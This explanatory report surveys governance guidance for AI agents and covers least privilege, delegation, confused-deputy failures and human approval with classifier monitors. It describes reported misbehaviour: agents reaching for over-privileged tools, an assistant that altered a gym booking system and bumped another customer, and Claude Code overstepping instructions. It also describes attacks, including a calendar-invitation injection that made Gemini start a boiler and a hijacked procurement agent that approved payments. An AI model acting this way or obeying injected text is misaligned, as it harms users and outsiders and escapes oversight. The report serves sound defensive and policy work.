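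Digital Watch's *WS #283 AI Agents* (2025) provides a summary and a transcript. The summary lists six recommendations:

- policy guidance ("soft law") in preference to rigid regulation
- more oversight where the potential impact is greater
- standards by which agents can authenticate themselves
- protocols that make dealings between agents safer
- better measures of performance, which distinguish costly errors from cheap ones
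- more education and contact between policymakers and the other parties

The list summarises an hour's conversation and has no standing beyond that. It is stronger on links between agents than on what a person should be able to do about them.

The most specific advice on control came from Will Carter, who leads Google's AI policy work. He said that an agent should hand important decisions back to its user, especially those that have large effects or are hard to reverse. An agent planning a holiday may search and compare by itself, but it should ask before booking anything or spending money. Users should also be able to choose which data the agent can read and delete what it has kept. Carter was describing Google's own approach, and a company that sells agents has an obvious interest in showing that users stay in charge of them.

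Carter also said that connecting agents across organisations is difficult because much of today's cyber security assumes that automated visitors ("bots") are bad, so websites try to block them. Legitimate agents look like bots too, so websites need a way to tell whom an agent represents. Google has developed a protocol for messages between agents, and Anthropic, another AI developer, has one that connects agents to data and tools. Such protocols may become the common rules of the open web, and a company whose protocol others adopt gains influence over those rules.

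Luciana Benotti, who heads AI research at Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, wanted people involved well before the approval stage. Suppose a government uses an agent to decide which families receive an energy subsidy. Wrongly approving a family wastes some public money, but wrongly refusing one may leave children without power to study by. Common accuracy scores count both errors equally. Benotti argued that people who know the field should help decide which errors matter while developers are still choosing a model, because human oversight comes too late for that decision.

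She supported this with an example from an Argentine school, where teachers had built a careers-advice agent. They noticed that it steered low-income students towards degrees with low tuition fees, although most universities in Argentina charge no tuition. A reviewer in another country might well have thought this advice considerate and approved it.

### Guidance written for agents

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the announcement by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, with separate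 advice for those who develop, sell and run agents. The agencies describe it as general information and accept no liability for the consequences of relying on it.

The agencies want people to be able to monitor and interrupt an agent while it works, approve certain steps before they happen, and audit and reverse the results afterwards. They also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by classing its own action as harmless.

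The agencies say organisations should treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, not as a separate discipline, which suits organisations that already have security staff and procedures. But they concede that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents, and that examining each component separately is not enough when faults come from how components interact. They refer readers mainly to MITRE, a US research organisation, and OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, for catalogues of threats. Their further reading includes OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, and they warn that an older OWASP list, written for language models, may miss attacks that only agents make possible.

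Singapore had published its guidance earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Its digital ministry (MDDI) claimed in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the guidance was a world first. The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

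IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that they limit the risks before deployment, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare the people who will use the agents. IMDA wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. IMDA also acknowledges that nobody can continuously oversee every agent's work once there are many agents. Organisations therefore have to choose where human attention is most useful.

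The May revision added risks that arise between agents. For example, a customer-support agent may grant refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks those refunds. Pricing agents at competing firms may settle on higher prices by observing one another, without any instruction to collude. IMDA adds that such outcomes are harder to test for and anticipate when the agents belong to different owners, particularly if the owners cannot inspect one another's systems.

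Reid and colleagues start from that difficulty. Their August 2026 report, the source of the three governance settings described earlier, tries to identify who is in a position to act on each risk. A firm can use it to find the limits of what it can do, and a government can use it to find risks that nobody can handle. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the Australian government department that paid for the work does not commit to any course of action. The report covers only failures that arise between agents, and it does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

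| Document | Audience | Legal force | Main advice on human control | Links between organisations | Physical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGF, December 2018 | Policymakers and other interested groups | None; a working group's report | None among its eight practices | General call to cooperate | Yes |
| IGF, November 2019 | Mainly policymakers | None; a draft for comment | Trust systems neither too little nor too much | Mentions supply-chain intermediaries | Yes |
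| IGF DC IoT, May 2025 | Organisations that make or use connected devices | None; good-practice guidelines | Provide for human intervention in high-stakes environments | Open standards and clear responsibility | Yes, its main subject |
| Digital Watch, June 2025 (IGF workshop) | Forum participants | None; a discussion | Match oversight to impact; Google would return hard-to-reverse decisions to the user | Agent authentication and protocols | Not among its recommendations |
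| Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | None; general guidance | Approve high-impact actions; be able to interrupt and reverse; keep to low-risk tasks | Outside tools and agents, seen from one organisation's side | Refers readers to separate guidance on industrial equipment |
| IMDA, January 2026, revised May 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | None; best-practice guide | Approve high-stakes or irreversible actions; audit whether oversight works | Yes, as a source of risk and of divided responsibility | In passing |
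| Reid and colleagues, August 2026 | Deploying organisations, policymakers and researchers | None; commissioned analysis | Establish who can act on each risk before deploying | Yes, its main subject | Not its subject |

The documents in the table that deal with physical devices contain the least advice on human control, and the detailed advice on control is about software. The maker of a household assistant that opens doors would have to combine the two sets of advice, with little help from either.

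### Where the authors agree, and how much that is worth

Google's representative, the six agencies and IMDA all want a person to decide before an agent takes a serious action that would be hard to undo. The agencies and IMDA also agree that an agent should have only the access its task needs, and that organisations should introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them. A vendor, a group of security agencies and an authority charged with developing an industry have different interests, so their agreement carries some weight.

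The agreement among these three sources carries less weight than three independent findings would. IMDA took much of its material on risks between agents from an earlier Gradient Institute report, and Reid and colleagues wrote theirs as a follow-up to the same report. IMDA also relies on OWASP for lists of threats, as do the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. Most of the support for the recommendations is reasoning and illustration. The agencies illustrate each type of risk with a hypothetical scenario, and IMDA's case studies include companies' accounts of their own products. Neither kind of example shows how often a recommended practice prevents harm. The agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to confirm reliably that an agent is secure.

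In its advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA warns against creating a single "all-powerful" agent and recommends several agents with narrow rules. The six agencies similarly recommend separate agents for separate functions. Each agent can then do less damage alone, but IMDA also warns that several agents sharing information are more likely to expose sensitive data and to behave in ways that no test of a single agent would predict. Dividing one agent into several therefore replaces an easily seen danger with one that is harder to test. This is probably worthwhile if the agents hand work over at a few fixed points, and much less so if they can pass it freely among themselves.

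The authors also mean different people when they write about human control. In Carter's proposal, the user gets the decision back. The agencies mostly mean the organisation that operates the agent. IMDA holds that organisation accountable, but also expects its employees and other users to act responsibly once they have the necessary information. Benotti would include the workers, teachers and students whom a system affects and have them help design and assess it.

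This choice matters most when an agent harms an outsider. A resident who approves her assistant's purchases protects herself from its mistakes, but she doesn't protect the shop. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face was neither the user nor the operator of the agents that entered its servers, so no approval step inside OpenAI would have given it a say. Among these authors, Reid and colleagues give this problem the most attention, because they ask in each case which party can act.

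The people who promote a practice may also sell it. At the IGF workshop, Anne McCormick of the accountancy firm EY said demand for outside assessments of AI systems was growing, according to Digital Watch, and mentioned that EY was about to publish something on the subject. EY has an interest in that demand, though outside assessment may well be a good idea, since a company has reasons to overlook faults in its own product.

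### Should agents do only low-risk work for now?

The authors disagree on how fast to adopt agents, and the Five Eyes guidance is itself inconsistent. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but in the conclusion they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which makes such tasks a first step rather than a limit.

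Later accounts differed on whether agents should start with low-risk tasks or be limited to them. When it announced the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes a progressive approach "starting with lower-risk tasks". In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

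Yet in July the same agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), had issued advice on using agents in cyber defence, which is not low-risk work. It asked for monitoring and a way to halt the agents. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency would let the agents' autonomy increase as confidence and assurance measures mature.

The detailed recommendations in the joint guidance fit better with low-risk work as a first step for agents than as a lasting limit. The agencies propose that other agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both other agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. These rules would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies also begin by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They may have meant the limit for most organisations and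 the detailed rules for those that would exceed it anyway, but they do not explain this. They want caution to last until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but do not specify how anyone would recognise when they have matured.

IMDA asks organisations to assess each proposed use by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, rather than setting one limit for all uses. The risk rises if the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, if it chooses its own steps, or if its actions are hard to undo. IMDA accepts that some uses are unsuitable for agents and that software with fixed rules would sometimes do better.

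Its example is Dayos, which sells software for automating office work and replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest tier, about 60 per cent of requests, without an engineer. In the middle tier, about 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

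Dayos is more cautious in its details than the six agencies, although the agencies' document sounds stricter. Dayos requires an engineer's approval where the agencies would accept approval from other agents. It also keeps its agent away from the riskiest work, which the agencies would allow with a person's consent. Dayos says it will reconsider once safeguards such as verification by several agents have been shown to work in real use.

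Much also depends on who decides that a task is low-risk. Dayos puts password resets in its lowest tier because it regards them as fully reversible. The person who requested the reset confirms it, and a reviewer later audits a sample. But if the requester is an impostor, the confirmation offers no protection, and resetting the password again does not undo the exposure of any emails the impostor has already read.

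The agencies give a similar example, though perhaps not as a criticism of their own rule. An organisation uses an agent to install software updates and lets it change almost any file. A dishonest insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. Installing updates is routine work, but the danger came from what else the agent was able to do, as it did with the assistant that summarised a calendar and turned on a boiler. A rule about low-risk tasks will not protect anyone who considers only the task and overlooks what the agent can access and which systems it is connected to.

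The case for a ceiling is that nobody can yet test agents reliably, and a simple rule helps organisations that lack the expertise to make finer judgements. The agencies also sensibly point out that a firm can sometimes abolish a low-value process instead of automating it. The case against is that a ceiling gives no guidance to firms that have already passed it. It also prevents firms from learning how agents perform on moderately risky work under close supervision, which would help show when the ceiling could be raised.

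Institutional interests probably explain some of the difference in emphasis. People blame a security agency for a breach, but rarely for savings that a firm missed. IMDA's role includes developing an industry, and its example comes from Dayos, which sells the product. Dayos reports that the change saved it $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent makes.

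Reid and colleagues ask an organisation to identify its governance setting before deciding whether to deploy, but they do not recommend a pace. Their approach improves on a rule based on the task alone. For example, a manufacturer can itself reverse a large transfer of stock between two of its own warehouses, while reversing a £50 order for parts from an unknown seller's agent depends on a stranger's cooperation, even though the transfer may look riskier. A strict ceiling is easiest to defend where agents deal with strangers or where nobody can undo a mistake. The case for going further under supervision is stronger inside a single organisation where a person has the time and authority to reverse what an agent does.

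## How can permissions limit what linked systems do?

An assistant with no access to the boiler cannot turn it on, even if an outsider hides an instruction to do so in a calendar invitation. Permissions are attractive as a control because they do not depend on the AI model's judgement. Ordinary software outside the model checks each action the agent attempts against a list of permitted actions and blocks any that are not on it. The list usually follows the rule of least privilege, which gives each system only the access its present task needs. Security teams have long applied this rule to people and programs, but it is harder to apply to linked agents, because an agent that passes on a task may also pass on authority that nobody meant to give.

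### How a linked system gets its authority

The manufacturer's buying agent from the earlier example needs its own identity before it can order any pumps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent unique cryptographic keys or certificates, so that other systems can verify which agent they are dealing with. The manufacturer should keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to any agent or key not on it, and regularly check it against the agents actually running. Reid and colleagues want separate identities even for copies of the same agent, because two copies running at once may do different things.

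The next step ties that identity to the principal, here the manufacturer, and to a named employee who answers for the agent's settings and behaviour. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the Microsoft services partner Avanade, has a rule that no agent goes live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*. He finds that firms often cannot really say who that person is.

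The agent then receives limited access. It might be able to read stock levels, send offers to two approved distributors, order the pumps and book their delivery, but not open the payroll or change a supplier's bank details. The agencies also advise limiting how long access lasts, by issuing some credentials that expire when the job ends and others only when the agent needs them for a sensitive action. A firm can also restrict what the agent connects to. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix told IT Brew that his agents can reach only specific targets, not the full internet.

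Finally, the buying agent may delegate, which means passing a task, and some authority to do it, to another agent. Suppose it asks a delivery agent to arrange transport. It should pass on the right to book one shipment, for up to £600 and until Friday, but not the right to buy pumps. If the delivery agent then asks a third agent to reserve a loading bay, the third agent can receive only part of what the delivery agent has. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of actions open to the three agents in that order, the rule is:

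P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The agencies add that no agent should be able to change its own privileges, and that each delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Without an expiry time, an agent would keep the right to book a shipment after the shipment was complete.

### Shared accounts and borrowed credentials

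These steps work only if each agent uses its own credentials. Suppose four agents share the manufacturer's purchasing account because it is quicker. The account needs every permission that any of the four needs, so each agent has all of them. The log records the account's name, so the manager cannot tell from it which agent placed an order. If one agent misbehaves, the manager cannot withdraw its access without stopping the other three.

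The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can also steal keys that organisations share among agents, leave unchanged for long periods or protect poorly. An attacker who then acts under a trusted agent's name may go unnoticed, because monitoring software looks for departures from normal behaviour and the name is familiar.

An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything she can do, including much that is unrelated to its task, and the log attributes its actions to her. Reid and colleagues advise against both arrangements.

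One advantage of borrowing is that the agent can never do more than its user. An agent with its own account that serves a whole office has no such limit, because it needs permissions that some of its users lack. The office can restore the limit by recording who made each request and allowing only actions that both the agent and that person may take. A junior clerk's request for the agent to approve a payment should then fail, even though the agent could approve the same payment for the finance director. Reid and colleagues think that mature standards already exist for linking agents to the people they act for inside one organisation, though identities that several companies would all accept are a harder problem.

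### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy failure, a person or system without permission to do something gets another system, which has permission, to do it. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the sender of the invitation had no right to operate the boiler, but the assistant that read the invitation did. Similarly, the insider's request was to "clean up" firewall logs that he could not delete but the update agent could.

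The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical firm that, to reduce friction, gives its procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts. The firm checks these permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent sends them. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

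The problem is older than AI, but Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further and calls such agents "confused deputies by construction". In tests reported in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written malicious text led four models to misuse their privileges in an average of 79 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on how the agent planned its work. An agent's own caution is therefore a poor substitute for a check outside the model.

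Giving agents narrower authority each time a task is delegated limits what a deceived agent can do. In the agencies' example, the firm could let one agent draft contract changes and another approve payments, and let the minor tool do neither. The attacker who took over the tool might still corrupt a draft, but could not use the drafting agent to send money.

Checking permissions again before each sensitive action can stop actions whose permission has changed or was never granted. The agencies describe a support agent that keeps relying on approvals from when it started, even after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component connected to it. The attacker uses these old approvals to reach account functions, then the agents that handle billing and refunds. A check at every request could have kept the attacker from reaching the account functions.

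The check must establish who originally made the request and what that person asked for, as well as whether the procurement agent may approve payments. If it checks only the agent's permission, the attacker succeeds, because the agent has that permission. Under Reid and colleagues' principle, a message from another agent does not prove that the principal authorised the action. The agencies recommend cryptographically signing authorised commands so that a later agent or tool can verify where a command came from and whether anyone has altered it.

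Even a genuine signature is not enough unless the system also checks that the action fits the request. The resident whose boiler came on did ask Gemini for a summary of her week, so an identity check alone would have let the boiler start. Comparing the action with her request could have blocked it, because summarising a calendar doesn't require turning on a boiler.

### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

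Reid and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with a company whose procurement agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace to buy server hardware. The agent may spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

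Reid and colleagues do not specify the price, so suppose it is $15,000.

| Stage | Limit on record | One check, at the start | Another check before commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation opens | $20,000 | Agent reads $20,000 | Agent reads $20,000 |
| Principal corrects the limit | $10,000 | Agent continues with $20,000 | Agent continues with $20,000 |
| Sellers' agent agrees to $15,000 | $10,000 | Agent accepts | Agent reads $10,000 and does not accept |
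| Result | $10,000 | A deal $5,000 over the limit, which the company must contest | No deal; the agent can seek a smaller order or ask the principal |

In both versions the agent bargains for days with an outdated limit, which does little harm because talk about $15,000 binds nobody. The second check matters because it comes just before the step that the company cannot undo alone. After that, its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the hardware.

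When the agent should check its limit depends on what commits the company. If a seller can bind the company by accepting the agent's offer, the agent has to check before sending it. The check must also read the limit in the access system itself, because an agent that consults its own notes will find $20,000 there and may rely on that figure without checking further.

A second check would not help if the principal noticed the mistake an hour after the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace provide a cooling-off period for such cases. They also suggest that the agent seek confirmation before the final commitment. A person who had to approve large purchases might have noticed the error, though this step would slow the process. The automatic check is less burdensome than either measure, but it only enforces the number on record, so it would have approved the purchase if the principal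 had never noticed the mistake.

### Homes with hundreds of devices

Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, proposed a similar scheme for connected devices at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, according to captions of *Progressing Global Good Practice for the Internet of Things* (IGF, 2023). When someone installs a device, he said, it should receive a strongly authenticated identity that other systems can validate remotely. It should also have a list of the devices it may communicate with and a way to verify incoming commands, and it should ignore everything else.

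In the home from the earlier examples, the front-door lock might accept commands only from the household hub. The lock would then ignore any commands from a hijacked light bulb. Cerf also considered visitors. If a repairer arrives with a phone, the home system might detect the phone and ask the owner whether to add it to the network. A guest may need permission to operate lights and doors, but that permission should end with the visit. He doubted that voice recognition was reliable enough to decide who may open a front door, since a burglar could speak the same command.

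Cerf worried about scale because a home could eventually have hundreds of devices, or thousands if every bulb has its own identity, and nobody wants to spend a weekend configuring them. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of devices. With n devices there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 devices make 45 pairs and 300 make 44,850. Most pairs never need to communicate, but a person or a system has to decide which ones do.

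Cerf proposed making configuration programmable. One way is to write rules for groups, such as "bulbs accept commands from switches and the hub". If the owner sorts 300 devices into ten groups, only 55 pairs of groups remain to consider, including each group paired with itself. Group rules are less precise, though. A rule that lets all motion sensors send messages to all locks also lets the sensor in the entrance hall send messages to the lock on the front door, even if the owner never thought about that pair.

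Hiroshi Esaki of the University of Tokyo told the same session that labels should cover the software functions running on a device, since functions can move from one machine to another. An update can also change how a lock behaves without changing its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring each software agent to prove cryptographically that it runs the expected, unmodified code. This is only a partial remedy, because the approved code may itself be unsafe.

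Others in the session questioned whether householders could use such controls. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic, pointed out that buyers of cheap devices may not have access to the passwords or underlying software. Sarah Kiden, a design researcher, mentioned research on the use of connected devices in gender-based violence. Permissions protect whoever controls the account. If an abusive partner set up the lock, he also chose its contact list, and his commands have a valid identity and full permission.

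### Keeping each user's data apart

The same rule applies to what an agent may read. An office calendar agent needs only the diary of the person who asked for help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite a bot that can read everybody's meetings as a typical mistake. Restricting access prevents leaks more reliably than telling an agent to be discreet, because the agent cannot reveal information it never received. In the meeting tests described earlier, GPT-4 often revealed the secret despite an instruction to be discreet.

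Reid and colleagues trace part of the problem to training, since most language models learn to serve one user at a time and cannot reliably track which facts belong to whom. They suggest giving each user and each task a separate working context, which is the text the model uses as it works. The agent should also receive only data it is allowed to pass on. For example, an agent finding a free hour for two colleagues can work from a list of when each is busy, without the titles of their meetings.

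Sometimes an agent has to send data that it should not see. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which the agent handles only placeholders. For example, a clinic's agent booking a taxi for a patient might write a message asking the driver to collect "PATIENT-4" from "ADDRESS-4". A separate program holds the real values, checks what the taxi firm may receive, and fills in the name and address. If the agent also included "DIAGNOSIS-4", the program would not fill it in. In a related method, the agent writes a short script for processing the data, and a special interpreter runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks it from going to forbidden destinations.

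Placeholders hide the values they replace, but a recipient may still be able to infer private information. If the clinic's agent books a taxi to the cancer ward every Tuesday, the taxi firm can guess the diagnosis. Reid and colleagues point to research in which agents revealed private information while being helpful, for instance by passing on someone's availability or explaining a refusal. Such hints add up over a long exchange, so a filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong.

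### Choosing among permitted tools

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses how much of its permitted power to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, but three had more power than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel procedure, with its checks and notifications, or bypass them by writing directly to the employee database. The less powerful tools sometimes failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

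Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios without first trying a weaker one that would have worked. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models chose powerful tools more often after weaker ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. People may also turn to stronger tools when weaker ones fail, but an agent can do so in seconds and without anyone nearby to object.

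In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios to test a simple remedy. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Across eight models, the notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which was half the original rate. Notes of the same format about response times had no such effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

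With most models, the notes alone mainly delayed the agent's move to a powerful tool until it had tried the weaker ones once. They worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent, but in nearly half the scenarios it still used a powerful tool or failed to finish. A language model drafted the privilege ratings, and an independent rater agreed with it on 82 per cent of a sample of 150 tools. In practice, the ratings would have to come from someone trustworthy, since a dishonest supplier could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

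Parkinson and colleagues present the notes as a complement to enforcement outside the model. If a personnel agent never needs to write directly to the database, the firm should remove the tool for doing so, so the agent cannot misuse it. Notes are more useful for tools that the agent occasionally needs. Both studies measure choices in simulations with invented tools, so they do not show how many real accidents least privilege prevents.

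### Harm within the limits

Permissions that look safe one by one can be dangerous in combination. For example, one agent in a firm may be allowed to read the payroll and write to a shared folder, while another may be allowed to read that folder and email suppliers. Neither agent can send payroll data to suppliers on its own, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing such combinations across an organisation's agents before deployment, to find those that need redesign or an approval step. The analysis can cover only the links that someone has recorded. The robot vacuum that opened a front door did so by triggering a motion sensor, which few people would list as a way to reach a lock.

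A single agent can also exceed the intended limit by repeating a permitted action. A limit of $10,000 per order does not stop it from placing ten orders of $9,000. Reid and colleagues mention limits on cumulative spending, which would prevent this. A cumulative limit requires a shared, up-to-date total. If several agents each keep their own count, they can all stay below the limit while the firm exceeds it. Reid and colleagues also advise firms that deal with unknown agents to consider what their own agents could do collectively.

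An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. In August 2026 Australia's cyber security centre issued a reminder about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The assistant evidently had enough access to make the change. Tighter permissions on the gym's side would probably have helped, because no customer's software needs the power to remove another customer. But no access check would stop a purchasing agent from spending its whole budget on the wrong pumps, because the purchase breaks no rule.

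Writing good limits is difficult too. The developer of an ordinary program knows what it does and can list the access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a language model can perform many different tasks, and that often the only person available to write the rules is a user who may know little about security. Agents therefore typically have the same access to all their tools, whether or not a task needs them. The paper suggests that software might infer suitable limits from the user's request, or that an administrator might write them. Inference saves effort, but software that misunderstands the request will also set the wrong limits.

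Tight limits also make agents less useful. Reid and colleagues found that firms often get an agent approved by restricting it to narrow, procedural tasks, which reduces its ability to solve problems in other ways. A travel agent that can reach only one hotel's website cannot try another when the first is full. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* treats this as an adjustable trade-off between safety and task success, with a setting for how heavily to penalise risky tools. The right setting depends on how much damage a mistake would do and who would bear it. If an agent keeps stopping because it lacks access, its users will be tempted to give it access to everything, as the firm in the procurement example did.

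## When should a person approve an action, and can reviewers keep up?

A person who reads a purchasing agent's orders before it places them might stop it from spending its budget on the wrong pumps, which permissions cannot do. An approval point is where software holds an agent's action until a person accepts or refuses it. The manufacturer in the earlier example could let its purchasing agent compare prices and draft offers freely, but hold each order until an employee has read it. Every approval takes time, and people check less carefully as requests multiply, so the manufacturer has to choose which actions need approval.

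### Sorting actions by risk

Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. A person would review any action that has a high impact, cannot be undone, reaches outside the organisation, is new, or is one in which the agent has low confidence. For the manufacturer, an order for 500 pumps at £90 each has a high impact because it commits £45,000. Sending the order is hard to reverse, unlike editing a draft. A first order from an unfamiliar distributor is new, so nobody knows how such orders usually turn out. Cancelling an order reaches outside the organisation because the distributor may already have packed the goods. The agent's own confidence is probably the weakest guide, because language models frequently misstate it.

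These criteria often conflict. An email to a distributor costs nothing to send, but the manufacturer cannot take it back, and it may reveal how badly the firm needs the pumps. If meeting a single criterion triggered a review, someone would have to read every outgoing email. The manufacturer could instead require approval when a mistake would be both serious and hard to undo, and lower the threshold when the action is new or affects outsiders.

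Claude Code, an agent that writes software, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, switching off logs and altering other people's work.

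When one agent delegates a task to another, the classifier also compares the task with the user's request before the receiving agent treats the instruction as authorised.

Designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. A pump order can usually wait until morning, but a car that stops at a junction to ask for permission blocks the road while it waits.

### When a review is worth its cost

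A review pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer notices and refuses it, and L is the loss a refusal avoids. The loss that review causes is c, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any good actions refused by mistake.

Suppose one order in 200 is wrong, a wrong order costs £4,000, and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong orders. Each review then prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.7 × £4,000, or £14. A two-minute review costs £1 if the employee's time costs £30 an hour, so it is worthwhile. If the action is a routine email and a mistake costs £20, a review at the same rates prevents an expected loss of 7p and isn't worth £1.

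A firm rarely knows these numbers. Serious failures are uncommon and companies seldom publish them, so the firm has to estimate p from a short record. Even if an agent has placed 300 orders without a mistake, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 100. The record may also become irrelevant when the supplier updates the model or the agent starts dealing with new counterparties. Attackers also choose when to strike, so past frequency is a poor guide to the next attempt.

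The reviewer's catch rate is just as uncertain, because it depends on how tired she is and how many requests she has already seen. The loss may also fall on somebody else. A manufacturer that counts only its own losses will review too few of the actions that could harm its distributors.

The rule is still useful when its two sides are far apart. In the order example, even if the error rate were ten times lower, the review would prevent £1.40 of expected loss at a cost of £1. Accurate estimates matter most for actions of middling value, where a small error in p changes the answer.

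### Forty agents and two reviewers

Suppose a firm runs 40 agents and each takes 30 actions an hour, for a total of 1,200. If a person needs two minutes to check each action, checking them all takes 40 hours of work every hour, so the firm would need 40 reviewers, one for each agent. If people review only the riskiest 5 per cent, there are 60 actions to check each hour, which is enough work for two reviewers. Even then, the two reviewers would have no spare time, and a queue would form whenever several requests arrived together.

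Reviewing just those 60 actions is safe only if they include all the harmful ones. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 actions are harmful, and reviewers stop 70 per cent of the harmful actions they see. The table gives hourly averages.

| Share of harmful actions that the sorting sends to reviewers | Harmful actions reviewed | Stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 83 per cent | 10 | 7 | 5 |
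| Half | 6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 per cent, no better than chance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 11.6 |

The reviewers catch the same share of what they see in every row, so the firm could not tell from their record that the sorting had failed. To find out, it would have to check a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review. If sorting worked no better than chance, about one unreviewed action in 100 would be harmful. A checker would then need to read roughly 300 of them, which would take ten hours at two minutes each, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one.

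The 83 per cent row is based on a real classifier, which Anthropic tested on 52 actions in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

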